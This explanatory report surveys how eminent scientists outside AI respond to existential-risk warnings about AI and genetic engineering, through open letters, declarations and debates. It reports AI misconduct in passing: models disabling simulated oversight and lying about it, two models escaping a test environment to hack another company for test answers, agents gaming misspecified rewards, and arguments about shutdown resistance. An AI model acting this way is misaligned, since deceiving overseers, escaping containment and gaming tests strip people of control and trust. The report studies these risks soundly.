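# How eminent scientists outside AI research respond to warnings of existential risk from AI and genetic engineering

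## What the warnings say and the ways a scientist can respond

Since the 1970s, scientists and philosophers have warned that new technologies, including genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), could harm humanity far more than any ordinary accident. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Reporters and campaigners often ask famous scientists from other fields about these warnings, and both sides of each dispute then quote the answers. Eminent physicists, mathematicians, biologists, chemists and economists have signed open letters, scoffed at the warnings, changed their minds or kept quiet. The value of each response depends a good deal on how close the scientist is to the subject and how much work went into the reply.

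### The two warnings

The AI warning is older than the present technology. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised early versions of it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, points out. In its current form it is a chain of five steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a condition known as superintelligence. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
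2. People find it hard to state their goals exactly, and hard to check which goals a trained system has picked up.
3. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to have more resources and to avoid being shut down.
4. A capable system with a wrong goal may therefore resist correction. Loss of control follows: people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.
5. Humanity then loses its say over its own future, or dies out.

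Popular accounts tend to add malice to this story. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, objected to this in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He explained that the fear is that a system would wipe people out as a side effect of using every available resource for its task. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found 12 speakers who made the full argument from misaligned goals and 4 who relied only on the gap in intelligence, arguing that we could not contain a far cleverer entity because it could predict and exploit us.

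Small AI systems already pursue goals their designers did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The first agent's reward was badly specified, while the second agent learned the wrong goal from a sound reward.

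Critics object most to the third step, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The argument depends on the last and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-preservation. Even if self-preservation is useful for many goals, it takes substantial extra assumptions to show that an AI would catastrophically refuse to be switched off. One partial answer is that developers may deliberately train AI to seek resources, as *Some economics of artificial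 superintelligence* (2025) notes, insofar as a system that can acquire resources does more valuable work.

Neither camp has decisive evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model well short of the best, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is some evidence that modern systems understand what people mean, but weaker evidence of what a much stronger system would do when acting rather than answering questions. On the other side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about it, though much of this behavior was due to the instruction. A physicist or an economist can follow most of this reasoning without knowing any machine learning, which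 probably helps explain its reach. But to judge whether training gives large systems dangerous goals, outsiders have to rely on specialists, who disagree with one another.

The genetic warning is simpler. Since the early 1970s biologists have been able to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a living cell. Cells copy themselves, so if a harmful one escapes and spreads, nobody can collect all the copies. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff gave this idea its best-known form: people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, "But you cannot recall a new form of life" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Erwin Chargaff*). The Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015) reports that Chargaff warned of the frightening irreversibility of such experiments in the journal *Science* in 1976.

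Most of the fears of that decade were narrower than Chargaff's. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist at the center of the episode, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), an article for the Nobel Prize's website, that the main aim was to protect laboratory workers, the public and the environment from harmless microbes that might become dangerous once they carried genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer. He added that hundreds of millions of experiments had since been done without a documented hazard to public health, a record that nobody had in 1974. More recent warnings, about engineered viruses and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's molecules), return to Chargaff's larger fear.

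Both arguments rest on the claim that a mistake would leave little room for a second try. They differ in how the harm would come about. A bacterium can spread without goals or intelligence, and biologists had long experience with germs that do, whereas the AI argument depends on how a kind of system that does not yet exist would behave.

### Who counts as an outside scientist

An outside scientist is an eminent researcher who made their reputation in a field other than the one the warning concerns. Examples for AI are Stephen Hawking, a cosmologist, and Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the strong nuclear force.

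Geoffrey Hinton is an AI researcher, although he won a Nobel Prize in physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the prize to him and John Hopfield in October 2024 for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The choice surprised many people, most of whom consider that work computer science, and Hinton said he was "flabbergasted", according to Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning wins the 2024 physics Nobel* (2024). Presenting his warnings as the view of "a Nobel physicist" wrongly suggests that they come from an independent outsider.

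Hopfield is harder to classify. The Hopfield network stores patterns and restores damaged ones step by step, using mathematics that describes the spins of atoms in a magnetic material. The prize honors its role as an ancestor of today's AI systems, so Hopfield is not an outsider. But knowing how such a network settles on a stored image is quite different from knowing what goals a language model might acquire. Max Tegmark, by contrast, moved from cosmology into AI, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) lists Tegmark among "leading AI researchers" without mentioning the cosmology.

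Biologists who judge genetic engineering are insiders, though some are closer to the work than others. Berg's own laboratory was preparing the experiment that first caused alarm. Chargaff was less of an insider. His measurements of DNA's bases had helped to overturn the earlier theory of its structure, but he disliked the new biology and once called it "the practice of biochemistry without a license".

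The biologists of the 1970s were in a different position from the physicists and economists who are now urged to follow their example on AI. They knew the organisms and techniques at first hand. They were also asking for limits on their own research, and Berg credits much of the public's trust to the alarm having come from people with every incentive to be left alone. Berg was one of the biologists he praises, but the incentive was real. The biologists could carry out the pause themselves by not doing the experiments. A cosmologist who calls for a halt to AI development gives up none of their own research and has no AI experiments to stop.

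### Five levels of response

Silence is the least demanding response a scientist can make. It must also be the most common, and it is hard to interpret. A columnist for Science Musings (1997), looking back over the ten years since Chargaff had published a plea for restraint in *Nature*, could not recall another scientist who had spoken out with such indignation. That is one writer's memory, and the scientists who stayed silent may have disagreed, not cared or had no time. *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, by the sociologist Bucchi, describes how Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, received so many requests that he drew up a form with check boxes for declining them, including lectures, television appearances and requests to cure the writer's disease.

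The next level up is symbolic endorsement, in which a scientist adds their name to a claim but no argument, by signing a statement, writing a book blurb or appearing in public. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them had surely thought about it for years, but a signature doesn't show which ones.

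A public statement that gives reasons lets readers argue with those reasons. In 2014 Hawking, writing with Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explained their alarm by saying that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. A reader who thinks AI will be easy to control can dispute the warning on that point.

A published analysis goes further, because it sets out assumptions and follows them through. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, is a good example of the type, although its author, an ecologist in Barcelona, is not a celebrity. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved the problem of giving AI the goals they intend, and asks what happens if superintelligence then arrives in an economy with few political limits on markets. The earnings that firms as a whole retain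 are

RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g,

where F is output, w·L the wage bill, i·K the payments to owners of capital, δ·K depreciation and g net taxes. Firms that retain more grow faster, so competition selects for firms that shrink the subtracted terms, much as natural selection would. Pushed to the limit, wages fall to what workers need in order to survive and keep working, and payments to owners fall to zero, so the rich are not safe either. The result is only as good as its extreme premises, near-limitless technology among them. Still, it is an ecologist using an ecologist's tools, and it locates a danger that better engineering would not remove.

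The most demanding response is to change one's own work. In mid-1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, publicly called for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments that they and their peers wanted to do. By Berg's account, everyone observed it. Scientists outside the field have no such experiments to stop, so changing their work usually means taking on something new, as the astronomer Martin Rees did when he helped found a research center on existential risk.

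### Why fame travels: the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation of why people listen to Nobel laureates. His 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with laureates, who repeatedly said that they got too much credit and unknown colleagues too little. Merton named the pattern after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more.

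The mechanism is a shortage of attention. Merton cites findings that any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists chose 15 to 23 percent of what they read based on who the author was. On a scale of how visible physicists were to other physicists, Nobel laureates scored 85 and physicists without awards 17. Readers use a known name as a filter, which is reasonable because eminent authors have usually done important work before, but it can go badly wrong. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a paper that had lost its author's name, then decided it had merit after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it.

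Merton was writing about credit among scientists, so extending the effect to public warnings is a modest inference. Bucchi quotes Kary Mullis, a laureate in chemistry, describing the prize as a key that opens every office door at least once. He also notes that 104 laureates signed an appeal for peace in Croatia in 1992, a subject on which a chemistry prize has no bearing. In a scientist's own field, past success gives readers some reason to expect that the next paper will be good. Outside that field, the scientist still gets attention, but past success gives readers much less reason to expect good work. How much less depends on whether general ability helps with a new subject, which this report discusses later.

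### How the arguments reach them

Eminent scientists often learn of these warnings from a colleague and seldom by searching for them. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the 1970s controversy to a student, Janet Mertz, who described the planned Stanford experiment at a summer workshop in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the workshop, telephoned Berg to object that the experiment would put genes from a virus that causes tumors in small animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg then asked other biologists for their views. Books can also alert people whom no colleague contacts, as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did for AI. That year, Muehlhauser named the book, along with remarks by Hawking and Elon Musk, as a cause of the sudden press interest.

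Since 2012, some organizations have also deliberately involved such people. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Rees, who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, with Tallinn among its five founders. At its launch that May at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wilczek was on a panel with the geneticists Ting Wu and George Church, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Church was already an adviser to CSER. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* records an invited conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, where AI developers met specialists in economics, law and ethics. The conference produced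 an open letter.

Rees is an astronomer, and two of the institute's founders, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, are cosmologists, so a physicist who gets an invitation from either body may well know the sender already.

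## Scientists outside AI who endorse the warnings about it

### The article of May 2014

In May 2014, the month the Future of Life Institute launched, Stephen Hawking published a warning about AI in the London newspaper *The Independent* with Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who becomes a superhuman machine. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

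The four began with the possible benefits of AI. They reasoned that civilization is a product of human intelligence, so machines that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They also argued that machines could surpass people, because no law of physics prevents particles from performing better computations than those in a human brain. Such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design, as Good had suggested in 1965, and then outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They expected earlier trouble from autonomous weapons and then from economic upheaval, but gave no probabilities for any of these outcomes.

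Three physicists could say with authority that physical law allows superintelligence, and they were right on that point. But their argument did not explain why a capable machine would have harmful goals and seek power to pursue them, which is the part specialists dispute most. They also had only modest signs of progress to cite, such as self-driving cars, phone assistants and a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

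They wrote that if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on, yet the world was doing more or less that with AI. The comparison works well against the view that we can wait because the danger is far off, since a distant arrival date is a reason to start preparing. It is weaker against the doubters of 2014, because the aliens have already announced themselves, while many of those doubters questioned whether superintelligence was coming at all. People would also have more control over an AI they were building than over a visiting fleet.

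The article ended with a mild request. The four scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem, and they invited readers to ask what they could do to improve the odds. The University of Cambridge (2014) fairly described the article as a call for more research. Its announcement also lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes the article names. Tegmark had also co-founded another. The biographical notes under the article give the authors' professorships and prizes but not these ties. The ties don't weaken the argument, but readers who took the four for disinterested observers did not know that some of them were recommending their own organizations.

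Tegmark seems to have done the recruiting. In *Cosmic Quest*, an interview from the same year, Naff introduced him as the physicist who had "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to the cause. Hawking became a founding member of the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, and the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* recalls that he sometimes answered emails faster than graduate students did. So he contributed more than his name, although it is hard to separate his part of the argument from that of his co-authors. Wilczek, who taught physics at MIT alongside Tegmark, also joined the advisory board, and eleven years later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. That is a steadier commitment than most signatories have shown, but it is hard to tell from the joint texts which of the reasons are his own.

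Around 2017, Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that people usually learn to handle a technology by making mistakes, but that nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI are exceptions because the first mistake might be the last. He called for faster safety research without asking anyone to slow AI research down. Elon Musk had already given the institute $10 million for this work, and its first round of grants in 2015 paid $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

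### Martin Rees and the events that must not happen once

Martin Rees came to AI from a general concern with catastrophes. His book on them, *Our Final Century*, appeared in 2003, more than a decade before the Hawking article. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote in a podcast summary that he gave humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100. But Rees told the magazine Vision, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, that nobody can really calculate such a figure, and that he meant at least a 50 percent risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization", which would not be an existential risk in the strict sense if people recovered from it.

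Rees's central argument is that people misjudge rare events. He wrote in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013) that people in rich countries worry too much about improbable air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened once. He told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and corporations were "in denial" about such risks.

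Some arithmetic shows how sensible people can arrive at this denial. Suppose that each year there is one chance in a thousand of an event that kills a billion people. Its average toll is a million deaths a year, not far short of what road accidents cause worldwide. But the chance that a whole century passes without the event is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent, so in nine centuries out of ten somebody who judged by experience would conclude that there was no danger. Rees said in a lecture for Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". He added that humanity's record of surviving storms, earthquakes and disease is no reason for confidence about dangers of a new kind.

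The maxim is correct, but an unfamiliar event may still be improbable. Rees accepts this and concedes that some imagined scenarios may be science fiction. His reasoning justifies investigating a danger, but it cannot establish the one-in-a-thousand figure.

On AI, Rees is closer to the skeptics than his reputation suggests. He told the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover, and he told Digital Science, for its series *TL;DR Shorts*, that people should worry less about a superintelligence taking over and more about things going wrong. He fears that someone will engineer a pathogen in a small laboratory that no inspector can find, and that societies will come to depend on networks that can fail within days. The failure of electricity grids and supply chains, which he described in an essay for the website Edge, can bring down a society even if no AI intends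 it.

Rees nevertheless signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *The Independent* a few days later, Rees (2023) focused on AI's advantage over people in managing fast-changing networks, and called for regulation and thorough testing before wide release. He may think takeover is unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, or he may have signed with other AI disasters in mind. His remarks to the podcast also came later, after October 2024, so his emphasis may have shifted. His signature alone would probably have misled people about his view. He also differs from most signatories over what would count as a loss. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviewed him about his belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and some later form of intelligence.

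### Four collective texts

Since 2023, most endorsements have been collective. Many scientists outside AI have signed one or more of four texts: the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration.

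| Text | Organizers | Signatories | Scientists from other fields | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, San Francisco | Hundreds | Martin Rees, Avi Loeb, David Haussler, Kevin Esvelt, Alan Robock | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Three research and policy institutes, with 20 partners | Over 200 at launch, 10 of them Nobel laureates | Giorgio Parisi, Jennifer Doudna, George Church, Joseph Stiglitz, Oliver Hart, Daron Acemoglu | An international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviors by the end of 2026 |
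| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 2,000 at launch, tens of thousands later | Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoglu | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, at the Vatican | Over a dozen Nobel laureates, among more than 200 participants | Laureates in physics, medicine and economics took part | No fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it |

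The Statement on AI Risk holds, in one sentence, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it two months after a longer open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause. The center said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the worst risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

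The center divides the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Rees, the astronomer Loeb, the genome researcher Haussler, the biologist Esvelt, the climate scientist Robock and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Tegmark is in the first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so this was not a protest by outsiders against the industry.

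Of the four texts, this one makes the plainest claim about extinction and proposes the least action. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so readers who wanted reasons had to turn to the AI researchers. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, worried about goals that people specify badly, harmful subgoals that a system works out for itself, and a kind of evolutionary pressure that favors selfish systems.

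The signatories of the Red Lines campaign warn of a wider range of dangers: engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights abuses. They are more cautious about loss of control, which they say "many experts" expect to become harder to prevent, and they do not mention extinction. They want governments to agree on prohibitions that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research center at Berkeley that Russell founded organized the campaign. Their launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

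The number of Nobel laureates who signed the call for "red lines" on AI, reported as ten, is a loose measure of its support among scientists outside the field. Two of them, Maria Ressa and Juan Manuel Santos, hold the peace prize, and Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won theirs for work on neural networks. The other science and economics laureates on the list are Parisi, a physicist, Doudna, a chemist who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the economists Stiglitz, Hart and Acemoglu. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out that the signatories did not state where the lines should run. The campaign's website gives examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on mass surveillance, with a caveat that these may not reflect every signatory's opinion. Signatories could therefore agree that limits should exist but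 disagree about what each should be.

A month later the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, in a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Extinction appears only in the preamble, last in a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Counts of the signatories vary by source and date. The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 at launch, the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000, the statement's website has shown 71,390 (including 5,000 from a parallel petition), and the campaign group PauseAI gives more than 110,000.

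Prominent supporters disagree about what the statement means. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence, and Russell, his co-author from 2014, as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording permits both readings, because a prohibition that ends when certain conditions are met is a ban until they are met. The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's website, it outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while in the press release "most" tasks are enough, a difference that would matter if a court had to enforce the prohibition.

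Tegmark argued for the prohibition on the radio program The World, in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He said that tigers are in zoos because people are smarter than tigers, and that building a smarter species would be like letting aliens invade. In 2014 the alien comparison had been used to argue for preparing for such AI, and he now used it to argue against building it. He answered the objection that nobody can stop a profitable technology by saying that human cloning could have been very lucrative, but scientists and the public rejected it. Cloning does show that such a refusal is possible, but no government thought it needed cloning to win a war, whereas many governments and companies fear falling behind in AI.

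The Rome Declaration was adopted at a meeting at the Vatican on 14–16 July 2026. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that participants heard expert presentations on frontier AI, military uses of AI and how a nuclear war might start. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. The people who adopted the declaration had therefore at least listened to specialists first, which can't be assumed of people who sign statements online. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, still told the press that AI is "a technology we do not understand".

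The laureates and their colleagues agreed that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit, fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless it can monitor such systems and halt them if necessary. Recursive self-improvement is Good's idea of machines that keep designing better machines. The participants also called for shared mechanisms, such as verification and outside evaluations, to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

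This restriction is narrower than the one of October 2025. It covers only one way of building AI and lapses once somebody can monitor the process and stop it, with no need for scientific consensus or public consent. Its narrowness may also make it easier to enforce. An inspector could ask a company whether people still take part in designing its next model and whether they can shut the process down, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. However, because the restriction applies only to "fully-automated" development, a company could get around it by keeping one engineer involved.

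Over twelve years, the demand changed from more research to a general prohibition, and then to a limit on one process, which Hawking and his co-authors had described in 2014 as a possibility for the far future. The claim about extinction did not get stronger along with the demand. It is most explicit in the 2023 text, which makes no specific recommendation.

### The connection with nuclear weapons

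Physicists have treated nuclear war as their responsibility since they built the bomb. Rees (2017), in *Watching the doomsday clock together*, begins with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which was founded in 1945 by worried physicists from the Manhattan Project, and goes on to newer technologies. Tegmark also paired nuclear weapons with superintelligence. Three of the four collective texts or their supporting material mention nuclear weapons: the 2023 signatories rank AI with nuclear war, the Red Lines organizers put nuclear command first among their examples, and half of the Rome Declaration's title is about nuclear weapons. The superintelligence statement is the exception, although two of its laureates had opposed nuclear weapons. Mather, an astrophysicist, had signed a declaration against them the year before, and Beatrice Fihn led the campaign that won the 2017 peace prize for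 its work toward a nuclear ban.

The Rome meeting grew directly out of nuclear activism. In July 2025 about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago, and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) they described nuclear war as the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". A year later the assembly in Rome called the AI race "equally dangerous". The two judgments differ but do not quite contradict each other, since AI might do as much harm more slowly.

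Two weeks before Rome, three members of the Chicago assembly spoke at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists in Germany. David Gross, who shared the 2004 physics prize with Wilczek, put the probability of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year and concluded that civilization has a half-life of 34 years. Physicists use the same calculation for radioactive atoms. The chance of getting through n years is 0.98 to the power n, which falls to one half when n is about 34. The calculation would work for any danger with a constant yearly probability, including AI, but the 34-year result depends on the 2 percent, which is Gross's own estimate.

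The chemist W. E. Moerner then connected the subject to AI. He said that in war games between AI systems, the models almost invariably escalated toward nuclear weapons, and that nobody knows who would be accountable for such a mistake. He wanted at least two people to take part in any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Lindau press release cites no study for the claim about war games, so it is hard to say how far the claim applies to current models. But there is a case for his rule even without it, because even a reliable system would shorten the time that leaders have to think.

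A scientist can accept this argument and still think superintelligence is a fantasy, because the danger comes from weapons that already exist and from commanders who trust a machine too much. Some signatories of the Rome Declaration may hold this view, so their support is weak evidence that they fear loss of control in the wider sense. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report that over a dozen laureates signed it. By the Lindau organizers' count, 129 support the nuclear recommendations from Chicago. The gap suggests that eminent scientists back a warning about nuclear war much more readily than one about AI, although the 129 names took a year to collect and many laureates may never have been invited to sign anything about AI.

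### An appeal from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after the meeting in Rome, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The full list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

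The signatories wrote that their companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that society may need "the option to buy time". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

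A security failure had just alarmed the industry. By Nolan's account, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan also reports that Anthropic said in June that its models were writing most of the code it adopted. The 2014 article had to argue from what physics allows, whereas the staff of 2026 were describing their own workplaces.

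They also had interests that a cosmologist does not have. A rule that binds every company spares each of them the competitive disadvantage of holding back alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But many of the signatories earn their living from the work that such a rule would slow. Unlike Paul Berg and his colleagues in 1974, they did not stop any experiments, and they gave competition as the reason.

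The outsiders in Rome and the insiders two weeks later were both worried about AI self-improvement, but the outsiders asked for more. They wanted to forbid it where nobody can halt it, while the employees wanted the tools to slow it. The two groups were not fully independent, because company staff had attended the Rome meeting and some insiders had signed the earlier texts. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement, the Red Lines call and "Pacing the Frontier". Even so, the employees' appeal makes it hard to dismiss worries about self-improvement as a belief held only by people far from the work.

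### Whether the signatories need to know about AI

The case for caution about AI depends mostly on general reasoning about uncertainty and irreversible harm, which physicists and economists understand. This is the best reply to critics, who often object that a physicist or a chemist knows little about machine learning and that their support for the warnings should therefore count for little. Understanding that an irreversible mistake calls for more care than a correctable one does not require knowing how a neural network learns.

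The reasoning has a simple form. A precaution is worth taking when

Δp × L > c,

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and c is the cost of the precaution. If L is enormous, a tiny Δp will do. Take the $6.5 million in grants that followed the 2014 article, and suppose that they lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, at about $800 each. A scientist who knows nothing about AI can check this and reasonably decide that the research was a bargain, even while thinking the danger remote.

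A prohibition needs a larger Δp to be justified, because c is larger. Suppose that superintelligent medicine would save a million lives a year. Each year of delay would then be justified only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Counting future generations, as the participants in Rome did, would greatly lower that threshold, and doubting that a ban would hold in every country would raise it. Whether a year's delay would achieve that much depends on two questions that general reasoning can't settle: how likely training is to produce dangerous goals, and whether researchers would use the extra year to fix the problem.

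So the reply defends the signatories of 2014 better than those of October 2025. Without some limit, it would also justify burdensome precautions against any imaginable disaster that nobody can rule out. The AI warning avoids this problem because it is supported by evidence from people who work on the systems, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' own forecasts. The superintelligence statement also leaves the hardest judgment to specialists, because the prohibition would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work is safe. Laureates in other fields can insist on that condition, but they aren't qualified to judge when researchers have met it.

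## Scientists outside AI who reject the warnings, and some who changed their minds

Freeman Dyson, Richard Smalley, Steven Pinker and David Deutsch all rejected warnings of this kind, but for very different reasons. Dyson, a physicist, accepted that the dangers were real but objected to the remedy. Smalley, a chemist, thought the machine people feared could never exist. Pinker, a psychologist, doubts that a clever machine would want to dominate anyone. Deutsch, also a physicist, thinks people would owe a truly creative machine the rights of a person. Dyson and Smalley were arguing mainly about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules), but people can make the same objections to warnings about AI.

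### The cost of saying no

In 1975 Dyson, best known for his work on the quantum theory of light and matter, published "The Hidden Cost of Saying No" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that people deciding whether to allow something risky should also count the harm of going without it. In drug research, one of his examples, the victims of a dangerous drug can complain, but nobody can say which patients died because a good drug came late.

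Dyson applied the same point to the pause in recombinant DNA experiments that Paul Berg and other biologists had called for in 1974. Berg agreed that the harm done by inaction should count, but replied that the biologists had asked only for a temporary, voluntary delay of two types of experiment. Dyson (1975) wrote back that he did not disagree, but still wanted them to look carefully at what would be lost "in time, in flexibility, in freedom from bureaucratic vexations". He suggested that they had said so little about this because biologists are embarrassed to claim that they work for the good of humanity. They say instead that they do it for fun, which makes it hard for them to plead that a delay would hurt the poor. As an outsider, Dyson could make that argument for them, and he wrote that the fate of "the starving millions of India" might depend on some technique that came out of Berg's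 experiments.

This is a good reason to listen to an outsider, even one who knows little biology. Dyson showed that a precaution can do more harm than it seems to, but he didn't show how much more, or estimate how likely a short delay was to leave anyone without a meal.

He returned to the subject after Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous because their products can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", but one robot can become many. These technologies also need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. Joy thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things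 they were meant to stop. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy was already taking an extreme position for caution, and the organizers asked Dyson to take an extreme one for freedom. Dyson described the debate in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, in a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of tiny robots that hunts people. Dyson, a physicist, showed that the swarm was impossible. Drag gets stronger as a flying object gets smaller, so a robot the size of a red blood cell could fly at only about a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". He then put this objection aside as beside the point, assumed that the novel was right about the dangers of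 biology, and made the rest of his argument without physics.

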